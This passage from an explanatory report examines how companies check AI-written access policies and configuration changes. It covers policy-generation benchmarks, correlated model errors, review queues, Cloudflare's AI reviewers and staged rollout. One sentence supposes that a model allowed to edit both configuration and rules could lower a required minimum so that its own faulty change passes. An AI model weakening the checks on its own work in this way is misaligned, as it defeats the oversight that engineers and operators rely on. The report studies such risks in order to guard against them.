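All of the shop's checks depend on rules people wrote, such as the minimum number of copies or the list of objects nobody may delete. Writing these rules takes time and specialist knowledge, so companies have begun to have AI models write them too. The relocation argument then applies again. If a model misunderstands what the company wants, the same mistake can appear in both the configuration and the rule that should have rejected it.

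### From a sentence to a rule

Amazon already sells a product that writes policies for AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can describe in ordinary language what their agents may do, and the product converts the description into Cedar, Amazon's permissions language. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as one that issues refunds, a gateway checks the request and blocks it if the policies don't allow it.

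AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how a language model translates an administrator's sentences into Cedar. A validator then checks that the result mentions only tools and inputs that exist. If it does, a solver looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Errors go back to the model, which tries again. When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, the solver also looks for conflicts between them. AWS lets customers log a policy's decisions before enforcing it.

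Cedar judges one request at a time, as InfoQ (2026) explains, so it can't express a rule about the order in which an agent does things. Amazon's newer language, Dogwood, can also refer to what the agent did earlier in the session. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. In simplified form, the translation is:

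```
forbid  issue_refund
when    amount > 500
unless  a supervisor approved the same charge in the last 30 minutes
```

Other sentences leave the model a choice. The bank blocks transfers once the total "transferred" in 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but its document doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The generated policy counts every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. A customer whose $30,000 transfer failed could be unable to retry it for up to 12 hours, because the two attempts add up to $60,000.

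AWS tells customers to read each policy alongside the sentence it came from, because validation can't confirm that the policy matches what the author meant. Small differences are easy to miss even when reading the two together. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar example below it requires `amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. AWS doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote the example. A search for rules that can never apply or that allow everything would miss this mismatch, because the policy is valid and allows some refunds but not others.

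### How often models write the wrong policy

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models 375 written requirements and asked for a Cedar policy for each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid policies in 98% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all of them. A solver then tested the policies, mainly against floors, which are requests a policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. Only 33.6% of Astra's policies and 30.7% of Opus's passed every check.

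Both models passed roughly 70% of the checks, but each requirement had about eight checks, so most policies failed at least one. The policies granted too much access more often than too little. Opus failed 40% of the checks for excessive access and 12% of those for insufficient access, while Astra failed 36% and 20%, respectively.

The failure rate depends heavily on the test. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written policies with reference policies that an ordinary program had compiled from structured rules. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 of 200 (66%) allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 passed all the checks on only 38% of the requirements. Software using GPT-5.5 had also generated the checks, and some of them may have been wrong, but the result suggests that the task is hard even for the model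 that helped set it. Both experiments used artificial requirements, so neither estimates p, the chance that a change is wrong, for a real company.

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 228 real GitHub projects. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each project's code, comments and documentation, but not its existing policy, and wrote a new one. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote example requests, each with an expected answer. People then judged a sample of 390 examples.

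| Policy language | Valid after repair | Same answer as the example requests | Sampled examples that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Most of the OpenFGA examples depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego examples depended on at least six. Between 41% and 56% of the projects' existing policies failed validation, depending on the language, although at least one project's files failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

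### Characteristic failures

Some rules never apply. In an example from AWS, a policy should let gold and platinum customers receive refunds, but the author joins the two conditions with "and" instead of "or":

```
customer_tier == "Gold" && customer_tier == "Platinum"
```

No customer has both tiers, so this permission allows no refunds. Customers would soon complain, but the same fault in a validation rule could go unnoticed for months. Suppose the shop requires at least two copies of each payment program, and a model writes the rule for programs labeled "payment" when the real label is "payments". The rule matches nothing, so a payment program with "replicas: 1" passes.

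Other rules grant too much. In one of Zhou and colleagues' requirements, a finance manager can make a payment only in business hours and only if someone has approved the invoice. Payments requested from the corporate network don't need an approved invoice. A policy that looks right at first has two permissions:

```
allow  if finance manager and business hours and invoice approved
allow  if finance manager and corporate network
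```

The network exception should waive only the invoice approval, but as written it also waives the business-hours requirement, so a manager in the office can issue payments at midnight. Each line looks reasonable by itself. Adding "and business hours" to the network line fixes the policy.

A missing exception causes the opposite problem. In a bookstore application that Mostofa and colleagues studied, the documentation lets publishers view their own books, while a comment in the code lets one named publisher view a book belonging to someone else. A model that reads only the documentation will leave that exception out. On 12 Cedar projects, DeepSeek's policies agreed with 92% of the example requests when it had code, comments and documentation, but only 58% with documentation alone.

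A test can also miss an error in a policy if it is built from that policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that writes Rego policies and tests for them. To create a request that the policy should allow, the system reads the conditions in the generated policy and adds any that the request lacks. If the policy wrongly required every doctor to work in cardiology, the system would make the doctor in the test a cardiologist, and the test would pass.

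*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) has a related weakness. It extracts components from the original sentence and generates both the policy and its tests from them. If the extraction step drops the words "during business hours", both will lack them. A model with permission to edit both configuration and rules could make them match more directly. If "replicas: 1" were rejected, it could lower the shop's minimum to one.

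### When the author and the checker share a mistake

Suppose a company runs two checks, each of which misses 10% of wrong changes. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of what got past the first, and together they miss only 1%. If both checks rest on the same misunderstanding, the second may miss everything the first missed, and the combined rate stays at 10%. In general:

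```
combined miss rate = first check's miss rate
                     × share of those misses that the second check also misses
```

In the earlier example, a company that made 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them wrong, had to raise d, the share of wrong changes it caught, from 90% to 99% to keep losses steady. Two independent checks would do that, but the benefit disappears as their mistakes overlap:

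| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Combined miss rate | Wrong changes that get through each month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 100% (the same misunderstanding) | 10% | 5 |

Nobody has measured how often AI-written policies and AI-written checks contain the same errors. Tests in other subjects suggest that this happens much more often than it would if the errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, even when the models had no known connection. More accurate models agreed on errors more often. A company that upgrades both the model that writes its policies and the model that writes its checks may therefore have fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may be common to both models.

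*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger pattern, with models picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average on questions they got wrong. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. These figures don't translate directly to policies. A multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers, so models will sometimes agree by chance, and weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even if their errors are independent.

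A photo-sharing application in Mostofa and colleagues' study shows how the problem could arise in access policies. The project's own policy let one user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The models writing the new policy couldn't see that name, and they let any signed-in user view the album. All 16 example requests, five from GPT-5.4 and 11 from GLM-5.2, were consistent with the new policy.

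Mostofa and colleagues treat this as a sensible generalization, and the album's name supports that reading. But if the project had deliberately restricted the album to one person, the 16 matching answers would not have revealed the error, because the restriction was missing from the material that all the models read. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated for this reason. Their system rechecks examples that disagree with the policy but not those that agree, so a shared error is less likely to be rechecked.

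### Which remedies have evidence behind them

AWS's product already checks policies automatically for rules that never apply or allow too much. This check would find the gold-and-platinum mistake on the first attempt. It would probably miss the midnight payments mistake, because that policy refuses some requests and allows others. AWS says the feedback significantly improves the accuracy of generated policies but gives no figures, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how many of their faulty policies a general check like this would flag.

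A company could also require each new validation rule to reject at least one bad file that a person has chosen. The shop's mislabeled rule would fail that test because it accepts "replicas: 1". The test takes little work, but passing it shows only that the rule rejects that file.

Example requests are easier for people to judge than policy code. In Mostofa and colleagues' study, two people independently reviewed each of the 390 sampled examples and found 3% to 8% of them wrong, depending on the language. Each review took 30 to 60 seconds. For the Cedar policies written by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 produced about 23 usable examples per project, so one person could approve a project's set in roughly 11 to 23 minutes.

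Even combined, the two models' examples exercised only 71% to 75% of the rules in the Cedar policies. Examples set at midday, for instance, would never expose the midnight payments. A solver could supply some of the missing examples by comparing the old and new policies. The study measured whether the examples were correct, but not how many faulty policies a company would stop by having an employee approve the examples.

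These experiments often use a separate author for the rules, but whether this helps is largely untested. Mostofa and colleagues chose different model families for policies and examples because a model tends to favor output like its own, but they didn't compare this with having one model write both to measure the benefit. A second model may avoid the first model's careless slips, but it can't supply a fact missing from the documents both read. The same doubt applies to AI reviewers of code. An author with other information, such as an employee who knows why a restriction exists, should make mistakes that are more independent of the model's, though none of these experiments tested that either.

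The remaining proposal is for people to own a small, fixed set of properties that no model may change. *AutoCedar* comes closest to testing it. Its model breaks a requirement into short statements, and a reviewer approves each one. The system calculates floors and ceilings from the approved statements and fixes them before the model writes the policy. If the policy fails a check, the model is shown an example of a request the policy decided wrongly, if one exists, and must change the policy rather than the check.

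With GPT-6-Luna, this method matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. Three runs produced no policy, and the other 19 produced wrong policies that passed every check, as AutoCedar requires before releasing a policy. In 16 of the 19, a floor required access that the reference policy denied. Settling the checks first cut the error rate among finished policies from 34% to about 10%, and all the remaining errors came from the checks.

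The reviewer can be a person or another model. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested how well people review, but they did show 14 people pairs of anonymous policy extracts along with a specific request. In 82 of 98 answers, people preferred AutoCedar's extract to the directly generated one. This suggests that readers can work with such material, but it doesn't show that they would notice a faulty statement before approving it.

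In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, a musician wants her band's members to be able to download her new album. A model could give each user a role called "band member", which would also admit members of other bands. Later checks would use the same role, so none of them could detect the error. A reviewer would have to realize at the start that the system needs a record of who belongs to which band.

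Zhou and colleagues measured how much a model gains from written properties. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Cedar policies and let it retry its failures. Its success rate rose from 43% to 64% when they told it which checks had failed, with example requests where available, but only to 45% when they told it just that the policy was wrong.

On 256 new combinations of rules for one invented organization, the model got 8% right from the written requirements alone and 58% when it also received the organization's checkable properties. Those properties were also used to grade its answers, so part of the gain came from knowing the criteria. After training on 1,024 of the organization's other cases, the model scored 95% without the properties and 97% with them. Software had generated the properties, so the experiment measures the value of having them but doesn't test whether it helps to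 have people own them.

A property can also be a narrow rule written in ordinary code. The system in *Structured Decomposition* searches the original text for phrases such as "their own records" and checks whether the generated policy contains a matching ownership condition. No explanation from the model can change the check's result, but the check covers only one kind of omission.

For the shop, the fixed set might contain three properties: payments never run on fewer than two copies, only the payment program may connect to the database, and nobody deletes a network policy without approval. The shop could keep them in a repository that the model can't write to and give each one a named owner. These properties would block "replicas: 1", the stray hyphen and the deleted file, even if a model had written every other rule. The owner of the first property would also have to raise the minimum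 to five before the holiday sale. None of these experiments measured how many outages such a short list would prevent, or how reliably its owners would keep it up to date.

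## Whether human and AI review keeps up with the volume of changes

If nobody has raised the shop's minimum number of copies before the holiday sale, only the colleague who reviews the pull request can stop a model's proposal to run payments on two. That colleague may have dozens of other changes to read that day. Some companies now also have AI models review each change.

### What a diff and a plan leave out

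The reviewer sees that one number has changed:

```
-   replicas: 3
+   replicas: 2
```

A preview of the effect on the cluster adds little here. Previews help more when a small edit has large consequences, such as Terraform destroying a machine and building another.

Neither the diff nor the plan shows how busy the service is. To judge "replicas: 2", the reviewer needs a graph of recent traffic and the date of the sale. In VK's example, the diff accurately showed higher limits for a payment service, but it didn't show that other teams' programs would run short of processor time.

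Dependencies are also hard to see, because a change may affect programs in another repository. Cloudflare's clean-up task passed review before the February 2026 outage, although the task and the server it called used different conventions for the same request. A file also rarely records why someone wrote a line, so a necessary block can look like a duplicate, as one did at Blended Labs.

Reading a change like this takes seconds, but checking whether it is right can take 20 minutes of looking at graphs and asking colleagues. A reviewer who is short of time can skip the check, and the approval in the repository will look the same.

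### What surveys and pull requests show

The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, Google's research program on software delivery. Of those surveyed, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generates (Google Cloud, 2025). The main result, according to Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*, is that AI improves throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, but often reduces stability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was definite but not huge.

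A survey can't establish that AI caused the instability. DORA attributes it to a higher volume of changes, which leads to more failures where automated tests, version control and feedback are weak. It also found that teams with slow processes and tightly connected systems got little or no benefit from AI. Waydev, a software vendor, writes that DORA ran no survey in 2026, so *DORA 2025* may remain the latest for some time.

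Google's *DORA ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes developers using AI to write code faster, which then piles up waiting for manual security reviews. In its sample calculation, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, which costs an imaginary company $344,000 in downtime. InfoQ (2026) notes that this rise is an assumption, not a measurement.

Studies of pull requests on GitHub measure review more directly, though they mostly concern program code in public projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that people wrote themselves. Pull requests that needed revision needed about the same amount in both groups.

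Other research found that reviewers did slightly more work on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which maintainers merged larger agent-written changes less often. It also cites another study in which most rejected pull requests received no comment on any particular line.

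Approving a change without reading it is more dangerous than rejecting one without comment, which is usually safe. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% at the start of the study period to about 12% by February 2026, close to the steady 14% for people's pull requests.

However, agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month of that study. Their changes may have been simpler, or reviewers may have looked at them less closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites another study in which automated agents did a substantial share of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent that wrote the code instead of checking its work independently. A pull request can therefore count as reviewed even though no person has read it closely.

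The acceptance rates also reflect repairs made by reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 manually inspected pull requests, warns against judging agents by outcomes alone, partly because reviewers sometimes improve a change before merging it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity went with a higher chance of merging for people's pull requests but a lower chance for agents'. Perhaps a long discussion usually improves a colleague's change but more often indicates problems with an agent's.

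These studies count merges, comments and delays, which can't show how many faults reviewers missed. Measuring that would take an experiment in which researchers plant known faults in configuration changes, vary who wrote the changes and how long reviewers have, and count the faults they find. Vatsa and colleagues' test with 14 people can't replace this experiment because it pointed them to a specific request, while a reviewer of an ordinary pull request doesn't know where to look or whether there is anything to find.

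### When the queue grows without limit

The number of changes probably matters more than the extra work on each one. At Spotify, merged changes per month more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by reviewing its quality controls, including its tests and its ability to roll back changes.

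A hypothetical company shows how quickly reviewers can fall behind. It has three reviewers, who each have two hours a day for reviews and spend 20 minutes on a change, so together they can review 18 changes a day. Before it used AI, the company made 100 changes a month, or about five per working day. Now it makes 1,000 a month, or 50 a day. The queue stays under control only while the work arriving is less than the time available:

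```
arrivals per day × minutes per change  <  reviewers × minutes each has per day

before:    5 × 20 =   100 minutes needed    3 × 120 = 360 available
now:      50 × 20 = 1,000 minutes needed    3 × 120 = 360 available
```

The queue now grows by 32 changes a day and holds 640 after a month of 20 working days. To stop the growth, the company could add six reviewers, let about two-thirds of the changes merge without human review, or cut the time per change to about seven minutes. Management would have to decide on the first two, but review time can also fall without a decision, as reviewers see the queue and hurry.

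Reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. Suppose 50 of the month's changes are wrong, automatic checks stop 30, and careful reviewers catch 15 of the remaining 20, so five get through. If hurried reviewers catch only ten, ten get through, and the company's losses double. At HelixML's ten seconds per review, reviewing all 50 daily changes would take about eight minutes. Ten seconds may be enough to approve a larger disk, but it isn't enough to look up a sale date.

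Delays become serious before arrivals reach the reviewers' capacity of 18 changes a day, because changes don't arrive evenly. A standard formula gives the average time from submission to finished review, in days, as 1 divided by the spare capacity, which is 18 minus the number of changes arriving each day. The formula treats the three reviewers as one fast reviewer and assumes that arrivals and review times vary randomly.

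| Changes arriving per day | Average time until review is finished |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 40 minutes |
| 9 | About 55 minutes |
| 15 | A third of a working day |
| 17 | One working day |
| 17.5 | Two working days |
| 18 or more | Grows without limit |

A small increase in review work can overwhelm a team that is already near its limit. If 11.8% more rounds of review meant 11.8% more minutes per change, the three reviewers could handle only about 16 changes a day. If they received 17 a day, the wait for review would no longer hold at one day, and the queue would keep growing.

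Figures from Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, fit this pattern. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own data on 22,000 developers, separate from DORA's survey. For 2026, it links AI use to a 16.2% rise in pull requests merged per developer and a 441% rise in the median time a pull request spends in review. In the example, a team that went from 15 to 17.4 changes a day, also a 16% rise, would wait about five times as long. Faros also reports that pull requests were 51.3% larger, which would add to the delay.

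Faros also reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) presents the company's results as a counterpoint to DORA's view that strong engineering foundations protect a team. Faros sells products to companies worried about these problems, so the size of its figures needs independent confirmation.

Other vendors agree on the direction but not on how long the damage lasts. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI's share of merged code is more than half and mentions concerns about the size and failure rates of changes. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams complain of pressure on reviews.

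Early in the year, CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software, found that AI-driven changes were breaking more often and taking longer to fix. Its report, *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), also describes a small minority of teams that increased their volume and stayed stable. By August, most teams' automated results had improved. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), drew on more than 22 million automated runs and reported that success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low. But unfinished work kept growing, with 40% more activity on feature branches than at the start of the year, and most teams were not delivering any faster. Automated tests seem to have adapted to the volume more easily than reviewers have.

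### Cloudflare's Codex and AI reviewers

Cloudflare has published the most detailed account of using AI to reduce its reviewers' workload. Its engineers write their standards as proposals called requests for comments, or RFCs. The company distills each approved RFC into short rules in the form "If you need X, use Y", with a link to the RFC for the reason. The collected rules, called the Codex, are mandatory for every engineering and product team. When an outage exposes a gap, experts write a new RFC.

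One rule comes from an outage on 18 November 2025. A program crashed on data it couldn't read because it called ".unwrap()", a command in the Rust programming language that stops the program if it gets an error instead of a value. The Codex now bans the command outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare claims that if the rules had been in force, reviewers would have rejected the code behind this outage and another in December. That is plausible, since the banned command is easy to find in a file, but Cloudflare wrote the rule after it knew what to look for.

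Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains how the AI reviewers work. When an engineer opens a merge request (or pull request), a program classifies it by size and by whether it touches security-sensitive files. Large or sensitive changes go to as many as seven AI reviewers, each with its own subject, such as security, performance or compliance with the Codex. The reviewers can read the diff and search the rest of the code. A coordinating model then removes duplicate findings, discards weak ones and posts a single comment.

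The system leans toward approval. A single warning doesn't block a merge, but a critical finding or a risk to production does. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent repair. Cloudflare published these figures for 10 March to 9 April 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge requests | 48,095, in 5,169 repositories |
| AI reviews | 131,246, or about 2.7 per merge request |
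| Median time per review | 3 minutes 39 seconds |
| Average cost per review | $1.19 |
| Findings | 159,103, or about 1.2 per review |
| "Break glass" overrides | 288, or 0.6% of merge requests |

AI review can keep up with AI-written changes on speed and price. A month of it at Cloudflare cost roughly $156,000. If people had spent 20 minutes on each merge request, reviewing them all once would have taken about 16,000 hours. Engineers there had often waited hours for a first review, so getting one within four minutes is a large improvement.

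The figures are much weaker evidence of the reviews' quality. Cloudflare praises the system's "impressive accuracy" but doesn't publish the share of findings that were correct or the number of faults the reviewers missed. The number of findings may include repeats, because the system reports an unfixed problem again at the next review. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer also adds up to only 145,207 findings. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the code quality reviewer's share in the same breakdown is nearly 9%.

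The low override rate is weak evidence of accuracy because it is a share of all merge requests, most of which the system presumably didn't block. If the system had blocked 2% of merge requests, or 962, people would have overridden 30% of the blocks. Engineers can also dismiss a finding they consider wrong by replying "won't fix", which doesn't count as an override.

Some of the saved time goes back into human review. When an AI reviewer finds a departure from the Codex, Cloudflare requires an additional manual review. The Codex reviewer produced 9,654 findings in that month, and at five minutes each, people would need about 800 hours to review them all. That time may be well spent because it goes to changes with a known problem, but these findings won't direct people to a change that breaks no rule.

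Cloudflare's sorting of changes by size would also suit the shop badly, because in configuration the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much damage a change can do. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and a coordinator that runs on a cheaper model. This makes sense for spelling corrections, but a one-line change to "replicas: 2" would normally get the same review.

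### Senior approval and the reports about Amazon

A company can also require its most experienced people to approve AI-assisted changes. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder in March 2026, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change after a series of outages on its shopping website.

Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may have slowed changes to those parts without requiring senior approval for AI-assisted work in general. The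 rule The Decoder describes remains unconfirmed.

Amazon confirms that it introduced peer review in its cloud division after the Kiro incident, but that is a different rule. It requires review by a peer, who need not be a senior engineer, and it applies to access to live systems rather than to code that AI helped write.

A senior approval rule would lengthen the queue. If only one of the three reviewers in the example is senior, the company can approve six AI-assisted changes a day instead of 18. Senior engineers are more likely to know why a line exists or which other systems depend on it, but there are too few of them to review every change that involved AI, especially if DX is right that AI already writes more than half of merged code. The rule also would not have applied to the one shopping-site incident that Amazon connects with AI, because AI had written none of the code.

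### Whether AI reviewers repeat the author's mistakes

Cloudflare's system has some protection against repeating the author's mistakes, because each reviewer starts with its own narrow instructions and the system uses models from several companies. Such a reviewer could well notice that an author had accidentally dropped the "replicas" line while editing something else, since the diff shows the deletion. Unlike most people, it would also check the fiftieth change of the day as carefully as the first.

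An AI reviewer is less likely to notice a mistake that comes from missing or outdated information. In tests on other subjects, models often make the same errors, but even two models with nothing in common would miss the shop's sale if the date isn't in the repository. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers lack the full context of why engineers designed a system as they did. They also can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated, and they struggle with faults that depend on exact timing, such as the one that deleted DynamoDB's addresses.

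The author and the reviewers may even read the same wrong instructions. Many repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project works, and Cloudflare's teams can also use it to instruct the AI reviewers. If the file is out of date, an agent may write an outdated change and the reviewers may approve it for the same reason. One of Cloudflare's AI reviewers checks for major code changes that should have included an update to the file, but this doesn't help when the file is out of date because the marketing team's plans changed.

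AI review can therefore keep up with the volume of changes when checking for mistakes that someone could find by reading the repository carefully. It helps with intent errors mainly by giving people more time to look for them. Suppose the company in the example sends people only the changes that delete something, alter access or affect payments, and AI reviewers handle the rest. If people receive ten of the 50 daily changes, the three reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each and use 200 of their 360 minutes.

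The people who write the files can also give both kinds of reviewer more to work with. The shop could record the reason beside the number:

```
replicas: 3   # spares keep payments up after a crash; 5 for the holiday sale
```

An AI reviewer or a new colleague could then object to "replicas: 2" and ask when the sale begins.

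## What staged rollout and automatic rollback catch after checks and review

A change can pass every check, win a reviewer's approval and still be wrong, but the shop doesn't have to apply it everywhere at once. Suppose a model told to speed up the checkout shortens the time the payment program waits for an answer from a customer's bank:

```
-   bankTimeoutSeconds: 10
+   bankTimeoutSeconds: 2
```

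Two is a valid number, no rule forbids it, and nobody's access changes. The reviewer doesn't object because most banks answer within a second. But a few take longer, so about 5% of payments now fail instead of the usual 1%. The repository doesn't contain the banks' response times, so the shop will learn them only from real payments.

### Trying a change on part of the system

In a staged rollout, software applies a change to a small first group of machines, often called a canary, and waits. If those machines stay healthy, the software applies the change to more machines and waits again. If they don't, it restores their last known good configuration.

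The shop could change one of its three copies first and wait 15 minutes. At 60 payments a minute across all three, that copy handles about 300 payments, and 15 fail. The two unchanged copies handle 600, and six fail. The failure rates are 5% and 1%, so if the shop allows a gap of two percentage points, the software restores the old setting. By then, about 12 more customers than usual have had a payment refused. If the shop had changed all three copies and noticed the problem after two hours, the number would have been about 290.

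In the loss formula, staged rollout and automatic rollback mostly reduce L, the mean loss per wrong change that gets through. The faulty setting reached only a third of customers, and only briefly.

The health threshold can be a fixed limit. At Cloudflare, for example, software measures a service's server error rate over ten minutes and compares it with a limit such as 0.1% (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, *Scaling with safety*). But if a large bank has an outage, payments fail on all the shop's copies, and a fixed limit would trigger a rollback of a harmless change. Comparing the changed copy with the unchanged ones avoids this, because the outage affects both.

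The first group also has to handle enough payments for a fault to show. If the shop took only three payments a minute, the changed copy would handle 15 in 15 minutes, with a 46% chance that none failed. The changed copy would need five hours to handle 300 payments.

### How Cloudflare, Microsoft and Meta release configuration

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but many configuration changes reached its whole network instantly, including those behind its outages of November and December 2025. Teams could stage these changes, but each had to do much of the work itself, and practice varied. Cloudflare then built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls back automatically. Teams can choose what counts as a unit of configuration, such as a data file or a single on-off setting.

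The company also changed what its programs do when they can't read a new configuration. They now keep using the old one where possible. If there is no old one, the program either continues with reduced functions or stops, depending on what engineers decided in advance. For the bot-detection program, the engineers chose to keep traffic flowing, which presumably lets some bots through.

Some Cloudflare services run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and non-paying customers get each change first. This limits the commercial damage, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use may not appear until a later stage.

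Microsoft's repairs to Azure Front Door address the delayed crash that its health checks missed on 29 October 2025. Tiwari and colleagues write that a server now finishes all processing of a new configuration before it reports success. They expect any incompatibility to show within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them.

Every server also received a separate process called the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first, and the processes that serve customers load it only after the Food Taster reports "Config OK". If the Food Taster crashes, those processes keep running with their current configuration.

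The Food Taster tests whether Microsoft's software can load a configuration, so it addresses E, the losses from faults in the reconciler, but does little against intent errors. If a model wrote a rule that sent the shop's customers to the wrong server, the rule would still load.

Meta's checks come closer to testing what a change does. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that every code and configuration change must pass through on its way into production. Many changes go first to a test tier that receives a copy of real traffic, then to a few machines or a small region, and then to the rest. At each step, the system compares measurements such as errors, crashes and memory use with limits or with the same measurements from unchanged machines. Most of Meta's deployment pipelines roll back the change when a check fails, and some pause and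 alert an engineer.

Each check specifies a measurement query, a threshold and the stages it applies to. The deployment system fills in which machines have the change, so a team can write "request error rate" once and use it at every stage. Teams can add their own checks, but most never changed the defaults. KL and colleagues concluded that improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

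Meta also runs the checks of other services that a change might harm. It finds these services by looking for past correlations between their measurements. This might not have helped in VK's example, where the programs that ran short of processor time were connected to the payment service only by sharing a cluster with it.

Meta said in April 2026, when it introduced a podcast on the subject, that AI makes developers faster and increases the need for safeguards. Its configuration team uses machine learning to reduce false alarms and to find which change caused a fault, though the company gave no figures.

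### Limits on the size and speed of change

Health measures react only after something has gone wrong, but a limit on the size of a change can stop it before it starts, by counting what it would do. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing* shows how to score a Terraform plan. Deleting an autoscaling group of machines adds 100 points, creating one adds 10, and modifying one adds 1. The same actions on a single machine add 10, 1 and 1. The rule accepts a plan only if its total is below a chosen limit and it does not change access permissions.

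The shop could adapt this to its own files:

```
stop and ask a person if, within 24 hours,
    100 × policies deleted + 20 × programs deleted + objects changed  ≥  30
    or the number of payment copies falls by more than 25%
```

Deleting database-access.yaml scores 100, so the software stops. Reducing the payment service from three copies to two scores only 1, but it is a 33% cut, so the second condition stops it. The stray hyphen scores 1 and goes through. A ban on all access changes, like the one in Open Policy Agent's example, would catch the hyphen but also stop every access change the shop wants.

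The limit covers a 24-hour window because a model could otherwise delete one program every hour without reaching it. The window doesn't prevent a slower decline, such as a model cutting five copies to four on Monday and three on Tuesday.

A limit should count effects on the system rather than lines of text. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested predictors of risky code changes on data from Amazon's Prime Video and a public dataset. Code complexity was a much stronger predictor than the numbers of lines added and deleted, which were noisy. Terraform's plan lists effects, but not always completely. According to Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, people should confirm that the plan contains the information they need before writing a rule.

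Rate limits suit automated processes that make many small changes. Tuber and Trumic explain that after a Cloudflare clean-up task withdrew customers' prefixes in February 2026, the company planned a circuit breaker to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly. The task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute, so a hypothetical limit of 50 an hour would have stopped it in less than three minutes, leaving about 99% of the prefixes untouched.

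Automatic responses to failed health checks need limits too. After its load balancers removed healthy machines during the DynamoDB outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail. Microsoft had a similar problem in Sweden on 29 September 2026, when traffic to an internal service behind its AI products rose to about 20 times the normal level. The service's health check required a database connection. According to Microsoft, copies of the service that were too busy to connect failed the check and restarted, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Service recovered within 20 minutes of engineers removing the database from the check, but by then the incident had lasted more than five and a half hours.

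A reconciler can block deletions. Rafay, which sells software for managing Kubernetes, turns on this protection by default, so a cluster stays even if its file disappears from the repository. The drawback is that the repository no longer describes everything that is running, and someone has to delete unwanted clusters deliberately.

### Waiting time and the number of changes

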